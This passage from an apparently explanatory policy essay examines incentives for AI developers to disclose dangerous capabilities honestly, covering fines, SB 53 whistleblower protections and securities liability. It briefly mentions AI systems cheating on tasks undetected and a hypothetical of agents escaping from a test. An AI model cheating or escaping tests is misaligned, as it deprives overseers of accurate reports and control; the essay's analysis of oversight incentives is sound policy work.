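(0.10 − 0.08) × F > $13 million,

which means more than $650 million. An honest developer would then face an expected fine of over $52 million for doing nothing wrong. Better ways to recognize a weak test would therefore do more good than larger fines.

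Hochberg finds two alternatives that need not favor concealment. One is to remove the reward for cheating, even when the cheating goes undetected. The other is to reward the system for honestly reporting that it cannot solve a task, and check some of those reports. A regulator could similarly give credit to a developer that admits its tests were too weak to rule out a dangerous capability. It would need to check some of these admissions too, since developers could make them instead of improving their tests.

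### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees are often the only people who know that a developer chose a weak test on purpose. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

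An employee who sues for retaliation has a good chance of winning. Once they show that their report probably contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is their narrow coverage. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, so "illusion" is too strong. But a salesperson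 or an engineer on another team who learns of a serious danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to outside reviewers such as METR. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that Illinois adopted California's whistleblower protections, while New York's RAISE Act has none. An employee there who reports a danger has to rely on the state's other employment laws.

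Protection matters because it raises the chance of exposure. Suppose 20 employees know that a developer hid a result, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%.

If protection doubled each employee's chance of speaking up to 6%, the chance that at least one would do so would rise to about 71%. This assumes that employees decide independently, but in practice each may assume that someone else will act or that silence must be acceptable. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew that the robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, yet the company left this out of its written reports.

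### What a developer tells investors

Securities law may give large developers a stronger reason to be honest than SB 53 does. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable to buyers if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or misleading omission, even if the company did not intend to deceive. For most later statements, investors must prove intent or recklessness. SB 53 does not count a fall in share value as damage, so investors must rely on securities law to recover such losses.

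If investors bought $50 billion of newly issued shares and the shares lost 1% of their value when a hidden hazard was exposed, the investors would lose $500 million. Even a 3% chance of having to repay that loss would outweigh the developer's $13 million gain from avoiding a delay.

Companies protect themselves by listing what might go wrong, but a warning can mislead if the event has already happened. In a 2021 case about a security flaw in Google+, Alphabet's social network, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that the company had described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. An AI developer that told investors its agents "could" escape from a test, after dozens had done so, might face the same argument.

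Employees can also help enforce these rules. SB 53 offers informants no reward, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission pays its informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The commission also accepts information from contractors and outsiders.

Securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. Shareholders can recover money only if the hidden fact was important to the value of their shares. A concealed biological capability that never led to a lawsuit or a new rule might not lower the share price. Revealing a concealed cyber capability could even raise the price if customers were willing to pay for it.
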